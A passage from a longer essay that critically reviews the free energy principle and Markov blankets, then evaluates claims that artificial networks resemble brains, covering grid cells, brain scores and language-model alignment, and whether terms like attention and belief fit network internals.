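Bruineberg and colleagues call this sort of blanket a *Pearl blanket*. It is part of a model, and the model's users can tell from it which variables they can ignore. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues compare the difference to that between rivers and contour lines on a map, where rivers stand for something in the landscape but contour lines are only a tool for reading it.

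They trace the second use largely to a simulation that Friston published in 2013. In it, short-range forces pushed particles around a "primordial soup" until they formed a clump. Friston recorded which particles influenced which electrochemically, picked the eight most closely coupled ones as internal, and found their Markov blanket by the rule above. On a plot, the blanket particles surrounded the internal ones like the membrane of a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues are not impressed, because one would expect a shell when particles are dense and affect only their neighbours. The result also depended on how many particles Friston picked as internal, what threshold he set for influence, and his decision to leave out the mechanical forces.

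Their main counterexample is the knee-jerk reflex. Spinal neurons make the leg kick when a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon or the patient's brain sends a command. If we treat the brain's command as internal, the spinal neurons belong to its blanket as its effect. The hammer is another cause of that effect, so it also belongs to the blanket and becomes part of the patient's boundary. If we treat the spinal neurons as internal instead, the blanket includes the leg's movement and anything else that could move the leg, such as a kick from a passer-by.

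The blanket's position depends on how much detail the modeller includes. One can object that the model is too crude, because the hammer really acts through the tendon, the muscle and a sensory nerve. If the modeller adds those steps, the nerve signal replaces the hammer in the blanket, but there is always a cause still closer to the neuron.

Getting from a Pearl blanket to a real boundary therefore takes extra premises. Some are technical. Organism and environment must have settled into a steady state, and we must be able to infer how they influence each other over time from the independence between their states at one moment. Friston and colleagues set out conditions of this kind in 2021, after other researchers had criticised the earlier mathematics as inconsistent. Another premise, a philosophical one, is that either the world itself is a network of probabilities or one model of it is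 right for reasons that don't depend on what the modeller wants to know. Someone who regards blankets as merely useful descriptions doesn't need this philosophical premise, but can't settle where an organism ends by finding a blanket.

Counting only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy doesn't help. Researchers have shown that a Watt governor, the spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, minimises free energy, and others have modelled the Earth's climate in the same way.

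Wiese (2022) replies that philosophical arguments based on the principle don't essentially depend on Markov blankets, and tend not to draw strong conclusions about reality from innocuous mathematics. If this is right, defenders of these arguments should be able to state the other premises they rely on, which is mainly what Bruineberg and colleagues ask them to do.

### Model structure and reification

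Andrews regards the free energy principle as a model structure without a construal. On this view, demanding that the principle be falsifiable is a category mistake, like asking for an experiment that tests calculus. One can test only the models that people build with the principle. Andrews therefore thinks much of the debate started from the wrong question, with critics complaining that nobody could falsify the principle and supporters presenting it as a theory of brains or of life.

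The history of the mathematics helps explain why people took it for a description of nature. In 1972 Richard Feynman described a way to approximate the free energy of a complicated physical system, which is a real energy measured in joules, by varying a simpler system until an upper bound on that energy was as low as possible. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp used this kind of minimisation in machine learning, where the corresponding quantity is purely statistical. Friston then described the minimisation as the movement of a system over time. Like the energy of Hopfield's network, variational free energy has only the form of an energy. Andrews therefore considers it reification to conclude from the match with physics that variational free energy is a measurable property of organisms.

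In *Making Reification Concrete*, Andrews (2022) defends the literature against the stronger charge. Andrews points out that nobody had yet defined reification, offers a definition, and concludes that the work Bruineberg and colleagues criticise falls short of full-blown reification. Bruineberg and colleagues say in a note that they don't accuse anyone of believing that the world is made of nodes and arrows. But some passages do seem to meet the looser definition in the first section, taking a feature of a model for a feature of its target. In 2018, Micah Allen and Friston wrote that a system exists only by conserving "its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables, which may correspond to a cell's physical boundary of fats and proteins, but that has to be shown for each model.

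### Replies to the charge of confusing map and territory

In their 2022 paper, revised in 2025, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston deny that they confuse a map with its territory. They distinguish the scientist's model of an organism and its environment from the model of the environment that the organism seems to embody. The principle, they write, lets scientists map "that part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map". Though limited, this reply is fair, because a historian can write about sailors' charts without mistaking a chart for a coastline.

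In the 2025 paper, Ramstead and colleagues accept that an object can conform to the free energy principle without literally performing inference. They call the inference "a useful explanatory fiction", which the object may or may not entertain. They therefore avoid mistaking the model for the object, but it also follows that conforming to the principle is no evidence of literal inference. If a bead and a brain both conform and only the brain infers, we need other evidence to show it.

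The 2022 paper also makes a more ambitious argument, based on the *principle of maximum entropy*. According to this principle, when we know only some facts about a system, we should choose the most spread-out probability distribution that fits them, so that we don't assume anything without evidence. Ramstead and colleagues argue that the free energy principle is equivalent to applying this rule to things that apply it to their own environments, and conclude that it gives the best possible model of such things. Even if the mathematics is right, the conclusion holds only, as they put it, "under the assumption that systems model their environments". Critics doubt that beads and bacteria do so.

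In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston compares the principle to treating the moon as a sphere. This describes the moon's path exactly, and the craters matter only to someone who wants to land there. Friston holds that, at the right scale, we can likewise describe the activity of large groups of neurons exactly as inference. The comparison leaves out that the activity of neurons in a steady state could hardly have failed to match some inference, whereas the moon's orbit could have turned out not to match that of a sphere.

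In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson offer a different defence of realism about the principle. They object to the argument that its models must be merely useful tools because they are not literally true of organisms. Scientific realists have never required literal truth. Galileo's frictionless planes don't exist, yet he used them to discover how real bodies move. A model can also be approximately true, or become more accurate as researchers add detail. Variational free energy is itself a simplification that replaces an impossible calculation with a feasible one.

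They are right that inexactness doesn't refute realism. But the bead's equation is exact, and we still have no reason to say that the bead infers. We can test Galileo's idealisation by polishing the plane, since the less friction there is, the closer a ball comes to the predicted motion. To defend "the organism infers" in the same way, one has to say what we should observe as an organism gets closer to ideal inference. Kirchhoff and colleagues partly agree. They say that the principle models a specific target only when researchers add a *process theory*, an account of how a particular system might carry out the minimisation. One such theory describes how a bacterium swims towards food.

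They also count Bruineberg and colleagues among the critics who commit the fallacy. The published version of *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* concludes, more carefully, that a realist about Friston blankets needs further assumptions, which is compatible with realism.

### What follows from a principle that is true of everything

In the blog post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher with a background in physics, accepts that the principle is true but questions its usefulness. Byrnes calls it an unfalsifiable tautology, and adds that every proven theorem is one. Noether's theorem, which links each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is a tautology that physicists constantly need. But Byrnes has so far found every specific claim about how the brain works easier to explain without the free energy principle.

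Since the principle covers bacteria as well as people, Byrnes doesn't expect it to help much with questions about human curiosity or self-reflection. Bayes' rule makes this objection precise. If the principle holds for an animal whether or not its brain performs Bayesian inference, its holding is equally probable under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the yearly accident table, so the principle can't make either hypothesis more likely. When someone claims the principle implies that organisms do something, Byrnes suggests trying to think of a very simple self-maintaining thing that doesn't do it.

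Byrnes also argues that talk of inference can make simple systems harder to understand. One can say that a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and turns on the heater to make the prediction come true. But suppose we connect two thermostats, set to 18 and 20 degrees, so that the heater runs only when both call for heat. Anyone who thinks in terms of switches can see that it will come on below 18. Someone who thinks of two equally confident predictions might combine them and expect 19. Some set of predictions may give 18, but one would probably find it by working out what the switches do. A weather computer really does predict, and we lose a useful distinction if we use the same word for the thermostat.

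*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, another blog post, concludes that none of these arguments is both valid and strong. It cites DishBrain as an example of a concrete claim drawn from the theory. In that experiment, researchers connected living neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong. The neurons received a predictable electrical signal when they hit the ball and an unpredictable one when they missed. The researchers reported apparent learning within five minutes.

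This is a good answer to the complaint that the principle never leads to anything specific. It suggested to the researchers that neurons would reorganise to avoid unpredictable input, which could have been false. But the experiment tested only this added hypothesis, since the principle would still have been true of the neurons if they had learned nothing.

### Hypotheses that could be false

Byrnes accepts one such hypothesis, that the cortex and thalamus together predict sensory input and correct their model when a prediction fails. If a falling ball doesn't bounce, we expect it not to bounce the next time. The hypothesis could be false, and it doesn't apply to the whole brain, which also contains circuits that regulate the heart. In *A preposterous principle?*, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy considers a similarly limited view, that hypothesis testing in the brain explains visual illusions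 but not action, and that the brain also uses other mechanisms.

*Predictive coding*, a more detailed theory in which parts of the brain send each other predictions and return the errors, can also be tested. Friston notes that it follows from the principle only with three further approximations, so evidence against it would count against those approximations, not against the principle.

Researchers can also compare hypotheses about which model a person is using. Bruineberg and colleagues describe a 2019 study of how people move their eyes to explore a scene. The researchers proposed several models that the brain might use, each with consequences for both eye movements and the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They scored each model for accuracy, with a penalty for complexity. This method can show that one model does worse than another, but the best-scoring model may still be poor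 if all the candidates are.

A more direct test is to change what an organism should believe and see whether its behaviour changes by the right amount. In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had people point at a target while a computer displaced the cursor that showed their hand's position. The displacement averaged 1 centimetre, with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, and people saw the cursor only briefly, sometimes blurred. Suppose the cursor appears to be displaced by 2 centimetres. If the blur adds an uncertainty of 0.5 centimetres, the best estimate of the displacement is 1.5 centimetres, halfway between what the person sees and the average they have learned. If the uncertainty is 1 centimetre, the best estimate is 1.2 centimetres. People did rely more on the average when the cursor was more blurred, as this calculation requires.

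They might have managed this without inference, by learning a separate habit for each degree of blur. An experimenter could test that possibility by changing the average displacement while showing only sharp cursors, and then showing a blurred one. People who combine a stored average with what they see should apply the new average to the blurred cursor immediately, whereas people with separate habits would have to relearn the blurred case.

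## Do brain-like results show that an artificial network works like a brain?

The free energy principle would hold for a brain no matter what the brain did. Comparisons between brains and trained networks are more informative because they can fail. A network might have no unit that responds like any known neuron, and its activity might not help predict brain recordings. Researchers have many times found units that do respond like known neurons and network activity that does help predict recordings, and some have concluded that these networks work much as brains do.

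### A unit for Spider-Man

In 2005, neuroscientists reported a neuron in a patient's brain that fired when the patient saw photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her, or her written name. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found similar units in CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. One responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of the word "spider", and Spider-Man.

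Chris Olah used to suspect that the link between artificial networks and neuroscience was superficial. Findings like this changed his mind. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he calls it "a very deep connection", because his team kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains.

Training produces the same features (properties of the input that units detect) in many networks. Olah compares this with convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve the same trait, as dolphins and bats did with echolocation. He warns that the comparison is loose, since convergent evolution usually concerns abilities, whereas features are part of a network's inner workings.

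Echolocation shows why that difference matters. Most echolocating bats call with the larynx, while dolphins make their clicks in their nasal passages. Yet prestin, a protein in the inner ear, has some of the same changes in both groups. Nobody could have told from the shared ability alone which parts would match.

CLIP's training task probably explains much of the resemblance. Pictures on the internet often contain writing, and a unit that responds to both spiders and the word "spider" helps the network find the right caption for either. The patient's neuron may combine pictures and names for a similar reason. But when the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, whereas a person would read the label and still see an apple.

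A search through thousands of units can also find some that resemble well-known types of neurons by chance, just as trying many equations makes a chance fit more likely. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how many such units to expect without learning.

### Grid cells in trained networks

Grid cells allow a much stricter comparison, because their firing pattern is so unusual. Each of these neurons, found in the entorhinal cortex, fires whenever the animal stands at one of many spots that form a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules that each have their own lattice spacing, which grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Many neuroscientists think that grid cells help with *path integration*, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements, as people do when they cross a dark room.

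In 2018 two teams trained networks to do path integration: Banino and colleagues at DeepMind, and Cueva and Wei in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*. Both teams found units with grid-like activity. This suggested that brains have grid cells because path integration requires them, or at least strongly favours them.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to track the position of a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, given its velocity. They varied the type of network, the training procedure and the way the network reported position. A network had learned the task if its error was below 10 centimetres, and it counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for "gridness". Most of the networks learned the task, but few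 had even one grid-like unit, even though the search concentrated on settings that had produced grids before.

Whether grids appeared depended most on the form in which the network had to output the position. When it output coordinates, no grids appeared, although Cueva and Wei had reported them in such networks. Nor did grids appear when each output unit had to be most active at its own preferred spot, with its activity falling off smoothly around it. They did appear when the target for each output unit was a narrow bump minus a wider one, so that the unit had to be active at its spot and suppressed in a ring around it.

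The explanation resembles the one for Turing's stripes, with the narrow bump as the activator and the wider one as the inhibitor. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths (standard deviations) of the two bumps and both have the same total, then in the simplest version of the theory the pattern that grows fastest has the wavelength 2π/k for which

e^(−σ₁²k²/2) − e^(−σ₂²k²/2)

is largest. With widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, the wavelength is 78 centimetres. If we double both widths, it doubles to 157. Without the second bump, the expression is largest at k = 0, which means no repeating pattern at all.

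The spacing therefore depends on a number the programmer chose. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this in trained networks, where the spacing grew with the width of the bumps. Almost every network also had only one module, whereas a brain has several.

The relative heights of the bumps also mattered. Several papers described the two bumps as equally high, but their code scaled each bump to the same total. When Schaeffer and colleagues followed the published description, the grids disappeared. In two dimensions, a bump twice as wide and equally high has four times the total, so it overwhelms the narrow one. The researchers then tried many other heights for which the theory allowed grids. Only one of 1,086 networks did at least as well as those with equal totals, and two more networks with its settings but different random starting weights failed.

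The targets were supposed to represent place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular places. Real place cells vary in the size of the area where they fire, and many have more than one such area. Networks whose targets had these features tracked position just as well but developed no grids.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed the theory of when grids appear, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that the result isn't fragile, because grids emerge reliably where their theory predicts them and fail to emerge where it doesn't. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, although the 1,086 networks suggest that its conditions, at least as Schaeffer and colleagues understood them, aren't sufficient. But they also gave up the simplest version of the original claim, that path integration alone explains grids,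 because in their theory grids also depend on a particular kind of target.

The question then is whether the brain's place cells provide such a target. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Some of the grid-like units may not even have been grids. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher's team had shown that the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network were indistinguishable from smoothed random noise. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) found grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space, and took this as support for the view that grid coding is effective for both brains and networks. If smoothed noise can look like a grid, their result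 could equally mean that the test for grids was too easy to pass.

Older models of grid cells did better by a stricter standard. In these models, the grid arises from connections between the cells. They predicted that two grid cells would keep the same relationship in every environment and even in sleep, which experiments later confirmed. Researchers can also ask what would make a grid the best solution. In *Actionable Neural Representations*, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) derived several modules of hexagonal grids from three requirements: a given movement must change the neural activity in the same way everywhere, firing rates must never be negative, and the code must be precise. The title of a recent review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), suggests that the matter is still open.

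### How a network's activity predicts a brain recording

Most comparisons now measure how well the combined activity of a whole layer predicts brain activity, instead of matching individual units.

1. Present the same pictures or sentences to the network and to a person or animal. For each one, write down the list of numbers in one layer and the response at each recording site, such as a neuron or a small block of tissue in a brain scan.
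2. Set some of the pictures or sentences aside. With the rest, find the weights β that turn the layer's numbers x into the response y at one site, by minimising Σ(y − Σβx)² + λΣβ². The second term penalises large weights.
3. Use these weights to predict the site's responses to the items set aside.
4. Score the predictions, for example by their correlation with the real responses, and repeat for the other sites and layers.

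Researchers often adjust the result for noise, since no model can predict the random part of a recording. They usually call the final number a *brain score*.

The test on new items is essential because a linear map with enough weights can usually match every response in the training data, even if the responses are random numbers. The language model GPT2-XL has 1,600 numbers per layer, each with its own weight in the map, and one widely used experiment has only 384 sentences.

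The method also fits separate weights for each recording site. If a site responded only to the length of a sentence, any layer from which the length could be worked out would score well, even if the network never used that information. The score therefore measures what information is accessible in the layer, which falls well short of showing how the network works.

Layers with more varied activity also have an advantage in predicting brain recordings. One study found that networks trained on path integration predicted recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did, even though, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, such networks learn few grid cells. They suspect the networks did well because their activity varies in many independent directions. One measure of this is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances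 in each direction. For ten directions with equal variance it is 10, and for three with variances of 90, 5 and 5 it is 1.2. Among the networks they compared, those with higher values predicted the mice better. They caution that this correlation isn't yet strong evidence, but two other groups independently found the same correlation in monkey vision and human hearing.

### Do brains and language models both predict the next word?

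In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. GPT2-XL predicted the recordings best, and in one data set it accounted for all the variation that was not due to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system may be optimised for prediction too.

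For *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity from electrodes in patients listening to a podcast. They concluded that the brain and the language model both predict the next word before it arrives, compare the prediction with the actual word, and represent words in a way that depends on context. An important part of their evidence was that brain activity carried information about a word before the speaker began to say it.

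That finding may have a simpler explanation. Neighbouring words are related, so activity that reflects "cup" also helps a linear map identify "tea" as the next word, even if the brain has predicted nothing.

Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth proposed a different reason for the high scores. Learning to predict words leads a model to develop features that are useful for many purposes, such as word meanings and grammatical roles. A brain that understands language needs many of the same features, whatever it uses them for. In support, they reported that the language model layers that best predicted the next word were not the best at predicting brain activity. They also found that brain scores were higher for representations useful in many other language tasks.

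*Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) tried to separate the possible causes of the match between models and brains by shuffling the words in the model's input. Shuffling makes the next word harder to predict but leaves the meaning of each word unchanged. If the match then gets worse, the cause must be poorer prediction or something else that depends on word order, such as the meaning of whole phrases. After comparing several versions of a model this way, the researchers concluded that next-word prediction and the meanings of single words could not explain the whole match. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2025) still called the relationship between prediction and the match "contentious".

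### Sentence length and slow drift

Both explanations assume that the scores reflect language. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three data sets Schrimpf and colleagues had used and found that much of the match had more mundane causes.

In the main data set, people read short passages of three or four sentences in a scanner. The signal in such scans changes slowly, so two scans from the same passage look alike whatever the sentences mean. Earlier studies had chosen the test sentences at random. If a fifth of the sentences are chosen this way, about 99% of the test sentences from four-sentence passages have at least one other sentence from the same passage in the training set. A model can then score well just by identifying the passage.

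Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that recorded only which scans were close together within a passage and contained no language. When test sentences were chosen at random, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did, and they accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. When the researchers held out whole passages, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed, with the middle layers going from worst to best.

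Sentence length and position in the passage also explained an earlier result, in which *untrained* versions of GPT2-XL, with random weights, had predicted brain activity surprisingly well. Some researchers had inferred that the transformer's design is itself brain-like, but these two features accounted for 98% of the success in one experiment and all of it in the other.

A random network registers sentence length because its units apply a function that reduces negative inputs almost to zero but leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. For inputs that follow a standard bell curve, the average output is therefore about 0.28 instead of 0. When the outputs for every word are added up, the total averages 1.4 for a five-word sentence and 2.8 for a ten-word sentence.

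Length and position did not fully account for what the trained GPT2-XL explained, so the researchers added a list of numbers for each word that stays the same in every context. Together, these simple features accounted for 81% and 90% of what the model explained. Adding features for word senses and sentence structure raised the figures to 90% and 98%. In the second data set, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82%. In the third, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

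Word meanings are part of language, and being able to partly predict a brain scan from them is a real finding. But a table of word meanings would do nearly as well as GPT2-XL here, and nobody thinks such a table processes sentences as people do. The recordings were also limited. GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the raw variation in the scans, and Feghhi and colleagues say the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger in data sets with more recordings per person.

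The same group later tested many more models and methods. Its 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributes the interesting connections in three data sets largely to "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". The journal version, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), is milder. It acknowledges that many studies avoid these mistakes and attributes only some of the apparent match to them.

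*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It ran the same analysis on three additional transformers and reports that high scores were specific to models of human language. If so, a network needs more than size and varied activity to score highly. The highest correlation was 0.65, for OPT-2.7b. But this study, too, found that information about position was key to the match.

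### Testing the score on a known network

Even a score free of such confounds could fail to identify the right model. Researchers can't check this on a brain, because they don't know which model of it is right. So Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used an artificial network in place of a brain.

The researchers used six image-recognition networks with very different designs. One network stood in for the brain, and they recorded 3,000 units in each of its layers while it processed 3,200 pictures. They then scored all six designs as candidate models of that "brain". In most cases, the candidate with the correct design had different random starting weights from the "brain", as two animals of one species might. Conditions were much better than in a real experiment, since there was no noise and the correct design was always among the candidates. They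 estimated that recording the same fraction of units as experimenters can record in a real brain would have meant at most 200 per layer.

The correct design was the best match for most layers, but another design matched better for several. When the "brain" was ResNet18, in which information flows only forwards, the best match for some layers was CORnet-S, which has feedback loops. A neuroscientist would have wrongly concluded that this "brain" had feedback connections. The researchers also compared 12 networks based on convolution, in which each unit responds to a small patch of the picture, with 14 based on attention. The two groups' scores overlapped in almost every layer.

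Scores on real recordings were even less decisive. For three of the four areas of monkey visual cortex that Han and colleagues examined, the scores of very different networks had a standard deviation below 0.03. One of the networks, AlexNet, predicted the monkey brain about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet with different starting weights. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a network is a better model of the brain, since even the correct design might not score higher.

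More data help to identify the right model but may not be enough. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a similar test with 20 vision models. They fitted the models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out, then generated artificial judgements from each model. The model that best fitted a set of artificial judgements wasn't always the one that had produced it.

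Another popular method, *representational similarity analysis*, doesn't fit weights. It measures how differently a system responds to each pair of pictures, then checks whether another system shows the same pattern of differences. Suppose one system uses only outlines and another only surfaces. Both will respond similarly to a cat and a dog and differently to a truck, the first because of the legs and tails, the second because of the fur. The two would score as similar on these pictures, though a picture of a truck covered in fur would distinguish them. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that systems that classify objects in quite different ways can get high scores for this kind of reason.

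*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes a harder test. Each area of the visual cortex resembles some of the other areas more than others, and this pattern varies very little from person to person. If a layer of an artificial network really corresponded to one area, it should resemble the other areas in the same pattern. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models that had looked equally good on earlier tests differed sharply on this one.

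### Is the inference a fallacy?

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) object to the form of the argument. Many researchers seem to reason that if a model's activity correlates with brain data, then the model does what people do. Guest and Martin accept only the reverse inference, that if a model does what people do, its activity should correlate with the data. Inferring what the model does from the correlation affirms the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it rained.

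They illustrate this with two clocks that look the same from outside, one with cogs and one with a microchip. Both show the right time, but studying the chip would teach us nothing about the cogs. They also point out that researchers treat successes and failures differently. A tiny change to a photograph of a panda, invisible to people, can make a network classify it as a gibbon. If a match proved that a network works like a person, such a mismatch should prove that it doesn't, yet researchers usually conclude only that the network needs adjusting.

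This is logically correct, but the same objection would apply to nearly every argument from evidence in science. Maxwell's inference about light has the same form, and it was a good inference because the two speeds were unlikely to agree by coincidence. Guest and Martin do say that they don't recommend applying rules of deduction to problems of induction. A brain-like score is weaker evidence the more often networks that work differently from the brain would get the same score. The experiments with known networks and with sentence length suggest that this happens often, and they are a stronger objection to the inference than the charge of fallacy is.

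Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defend networks as explanations of the brain in a two-part article, *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. They argue that a model need not match the brain in every detail, because two brains of the same species don't either. A fair standard is that the map from model to brain should be no looser than the map we need between two brains. *Only Brains Align with Brains* applies a similar standard, and current models often fall short of it.

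They also argue from the *contravariance principle*, the idea that harder tasks can be done in fewer ways. Telling the time is easy, so clocks can work in many ways. But if only a few kinds of system can recognise objects from any angle and in any light, then a network that succeeds probably resembles the brain in some important respect. This would also explain why networks with such different designs get similar scores on the monkey recordings, since they would all have had to learn similar features.

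The principle is plausible, but it supports a claim about features, not about the parts that compute them. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues expect brains and networks to share abstract variables that a task requires, such as one that represents round red objects in a system that looks for ripe apples, but they don't expect single units to match without further constraints. The grid cells also show that we can't judge by intuition how much a task restricts its solutions. Path integration looked demanding, yet thousands of networks learned it without developing grid cells.

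### Changing the stimulus, changing the model

The best evidence for networks as models of the brain comes from experiments that use them to control brain activity. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design strange pictures that made neurons in a monkey's visual cortex fire more than ordinary pictures did. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used GPT2-XL to choose sentences that should increase or reduce activity in the language areas of the human brain. The sentences had the intended effects in people whose data had not been used to fit the model. All the sentences were six words long, so length can't explain the result.

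These are precise predictions about cases that nobody had tried, and they show that the models capture much of what these brain areas respond to. But the predictions concern only the relation between stimulus and response, and a model can get that relation right while computing it differently from the brain, just as the circuit with a dial reproduces the shock absorber's behavior by different means.

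Researchers have also begun to change the model and observe the effects. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to predict brain recordings badly while remaining good at ordinary language modelling. Comparison models went through a similar procedure that preserved their match with the brain. Across several models and data sets, the models that had lost this match did worse than the comparison models on tests of linguistic ability. In many cases, training a model to predict the brain recordings more accurately improved its results.

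This experiment is more informative than a correlation between brain scores and ability across existing models, which also differ in size and training data. It shows that the information a model needs to predict brain recordings overlaps with the information it needs for language tasks. But we would also expect this overlap if Antonello and Huth's explanation is right. If the recordings reflect word meanings and grammar, a model that can no longer predict them has probably lost some information about both. The experiment is therefore evidence that brain and model share features, but it leaves open whether they compute those features in the same way.

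*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examines which brain responses language models predict poorly. These tended to involve social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. GPT-2 XL's predictions improved after further training on these subjects. This again fits an explanation based on the information a model carries, although the texts were all stories.

A similar dispute has started over models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers reported that such models write more on the problems that take people longer, and argued that this makes them good models of human reasoning. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that a correlation can't establish the causal link this argument assumes. Long division takes more steps than adding two small numbers,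 whatever method is used in almost all cases, so harder problems would take both people and models longer even if the two solved them quite differently.

Many researchers remain optimistic. AlKhamissi (2025) describes language models as especially promising models of the brain's language network, and The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* recommends disturbing and altering them, as biologists do with mice. To test for a shared mechanism, though, researchers would have to disturb both systems in corresponding ways. They could, for example, disable the units a model uses to work out who did what to whom, briefly disrupt the matching brain area with magnetic pulses, and see whether the model and the person then get the same sentences wrong. At present, they would usually have to choose the matching area using the same linear maps whose meaning is in dispute.

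## When does a word for a mental state fit what is found inside a network?

Brain scores compare the numbers in a network with numbers from a brain. Researchers also borrow words, writing that a network attends, believes, introspects or has a global workspace. Such a word may sum up what someone measured, but it may also imply properties that nobody has looked for.

### A loop called UNDERSTAND

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of AI researchers who named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the parts would have. He argued that a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. McDermott suggested that the programmer call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does part of what understanding takes. One of his examples of these "wishful mnemonics"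 was the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s that solved logic puzzles. He thought the name "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have caused less excitement. Ireson-Paine, in a commentary also called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, points out that McDermott admits to making the same mistakes himself.

McDermott's programmers wrote the loop and could name it before it did anything. Interpretability researchers usually find and measure a pattern of activity that nobody designed before they look for a name, so they have some evidence when they choose one. But the renaming test still works, because replacing the word with G0034 shows which conclusions follow from the measurements and which rely on the word's ordinary meaning.

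### Attention as a weighted average

The word "attention" fits poorly. An attention step in a transformer only takes a weighted average of the values for different pieces of text. One kind of Hopfield network, a model of memory, uses the same update, so "recall" would have been about as good a name.

In psychology, attention is a limited capacity for selecting some things at the expense of others. In one experiment, people counted the passes in a video of a basketball game, and about half of them failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the players. Within a single attention head of a transformer, attention weights are also limited, since more weight on one piece of text leaves less for the rest. But GPT2-XL has 1,200 heads, and each computes its own weights for every piece of text. The heads don't draw on a common supply, so one head can put all its weight on one piece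 without leaving less for the other heads to put elsewhere.

A large weight doesn't imply a large effect. A piece with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the sum, while a piece with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. The weights also have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, and many heads then put most of their weight on the first piece of text, whatever it is.

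The name "attention" does little harm among engineers, because the formula defines what they mean by it. It misleads when someone sees a large weight on a word and concludes that the model noticed or considered that word. If we called the operation a weighted average, nobody would draw that conclusion without further evidence.

### Belief as a point in a triangle

In the theory of Bayesian inference, an observer's *belief state* is a probability distribution over the hidden causes of what it observes. Suppose that one of two causes, A or B, produces a series of high and low tones, and that we start by giving each cause 50%. A high tone has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. When we hear one, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to

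(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The active cause has a 10% chance of switching before the next tone. The probability of A is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and that of B is 26%.

If a low tone follows, and low tones are as typical of B as high tones are of A, the same steps lower the probability of A to 43%. If the low tone had come first and the high tone second, the probability of A would be 57%. An observer who only counted tones would miss this difference, because the counts are the same.

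Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, asked whether a transformer that learns to predict such a series keeps track of belief states. Their main example had three hidden states, so a belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point, and the same rule would move all the points of the triangle into a smaller region. After many symbols, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers calculated this fractal and looked for it in the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. A linear map from the residual stream to the triangle closely reproduced the predicted fractal. A closer match also went with better predictions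 of the next symbol.

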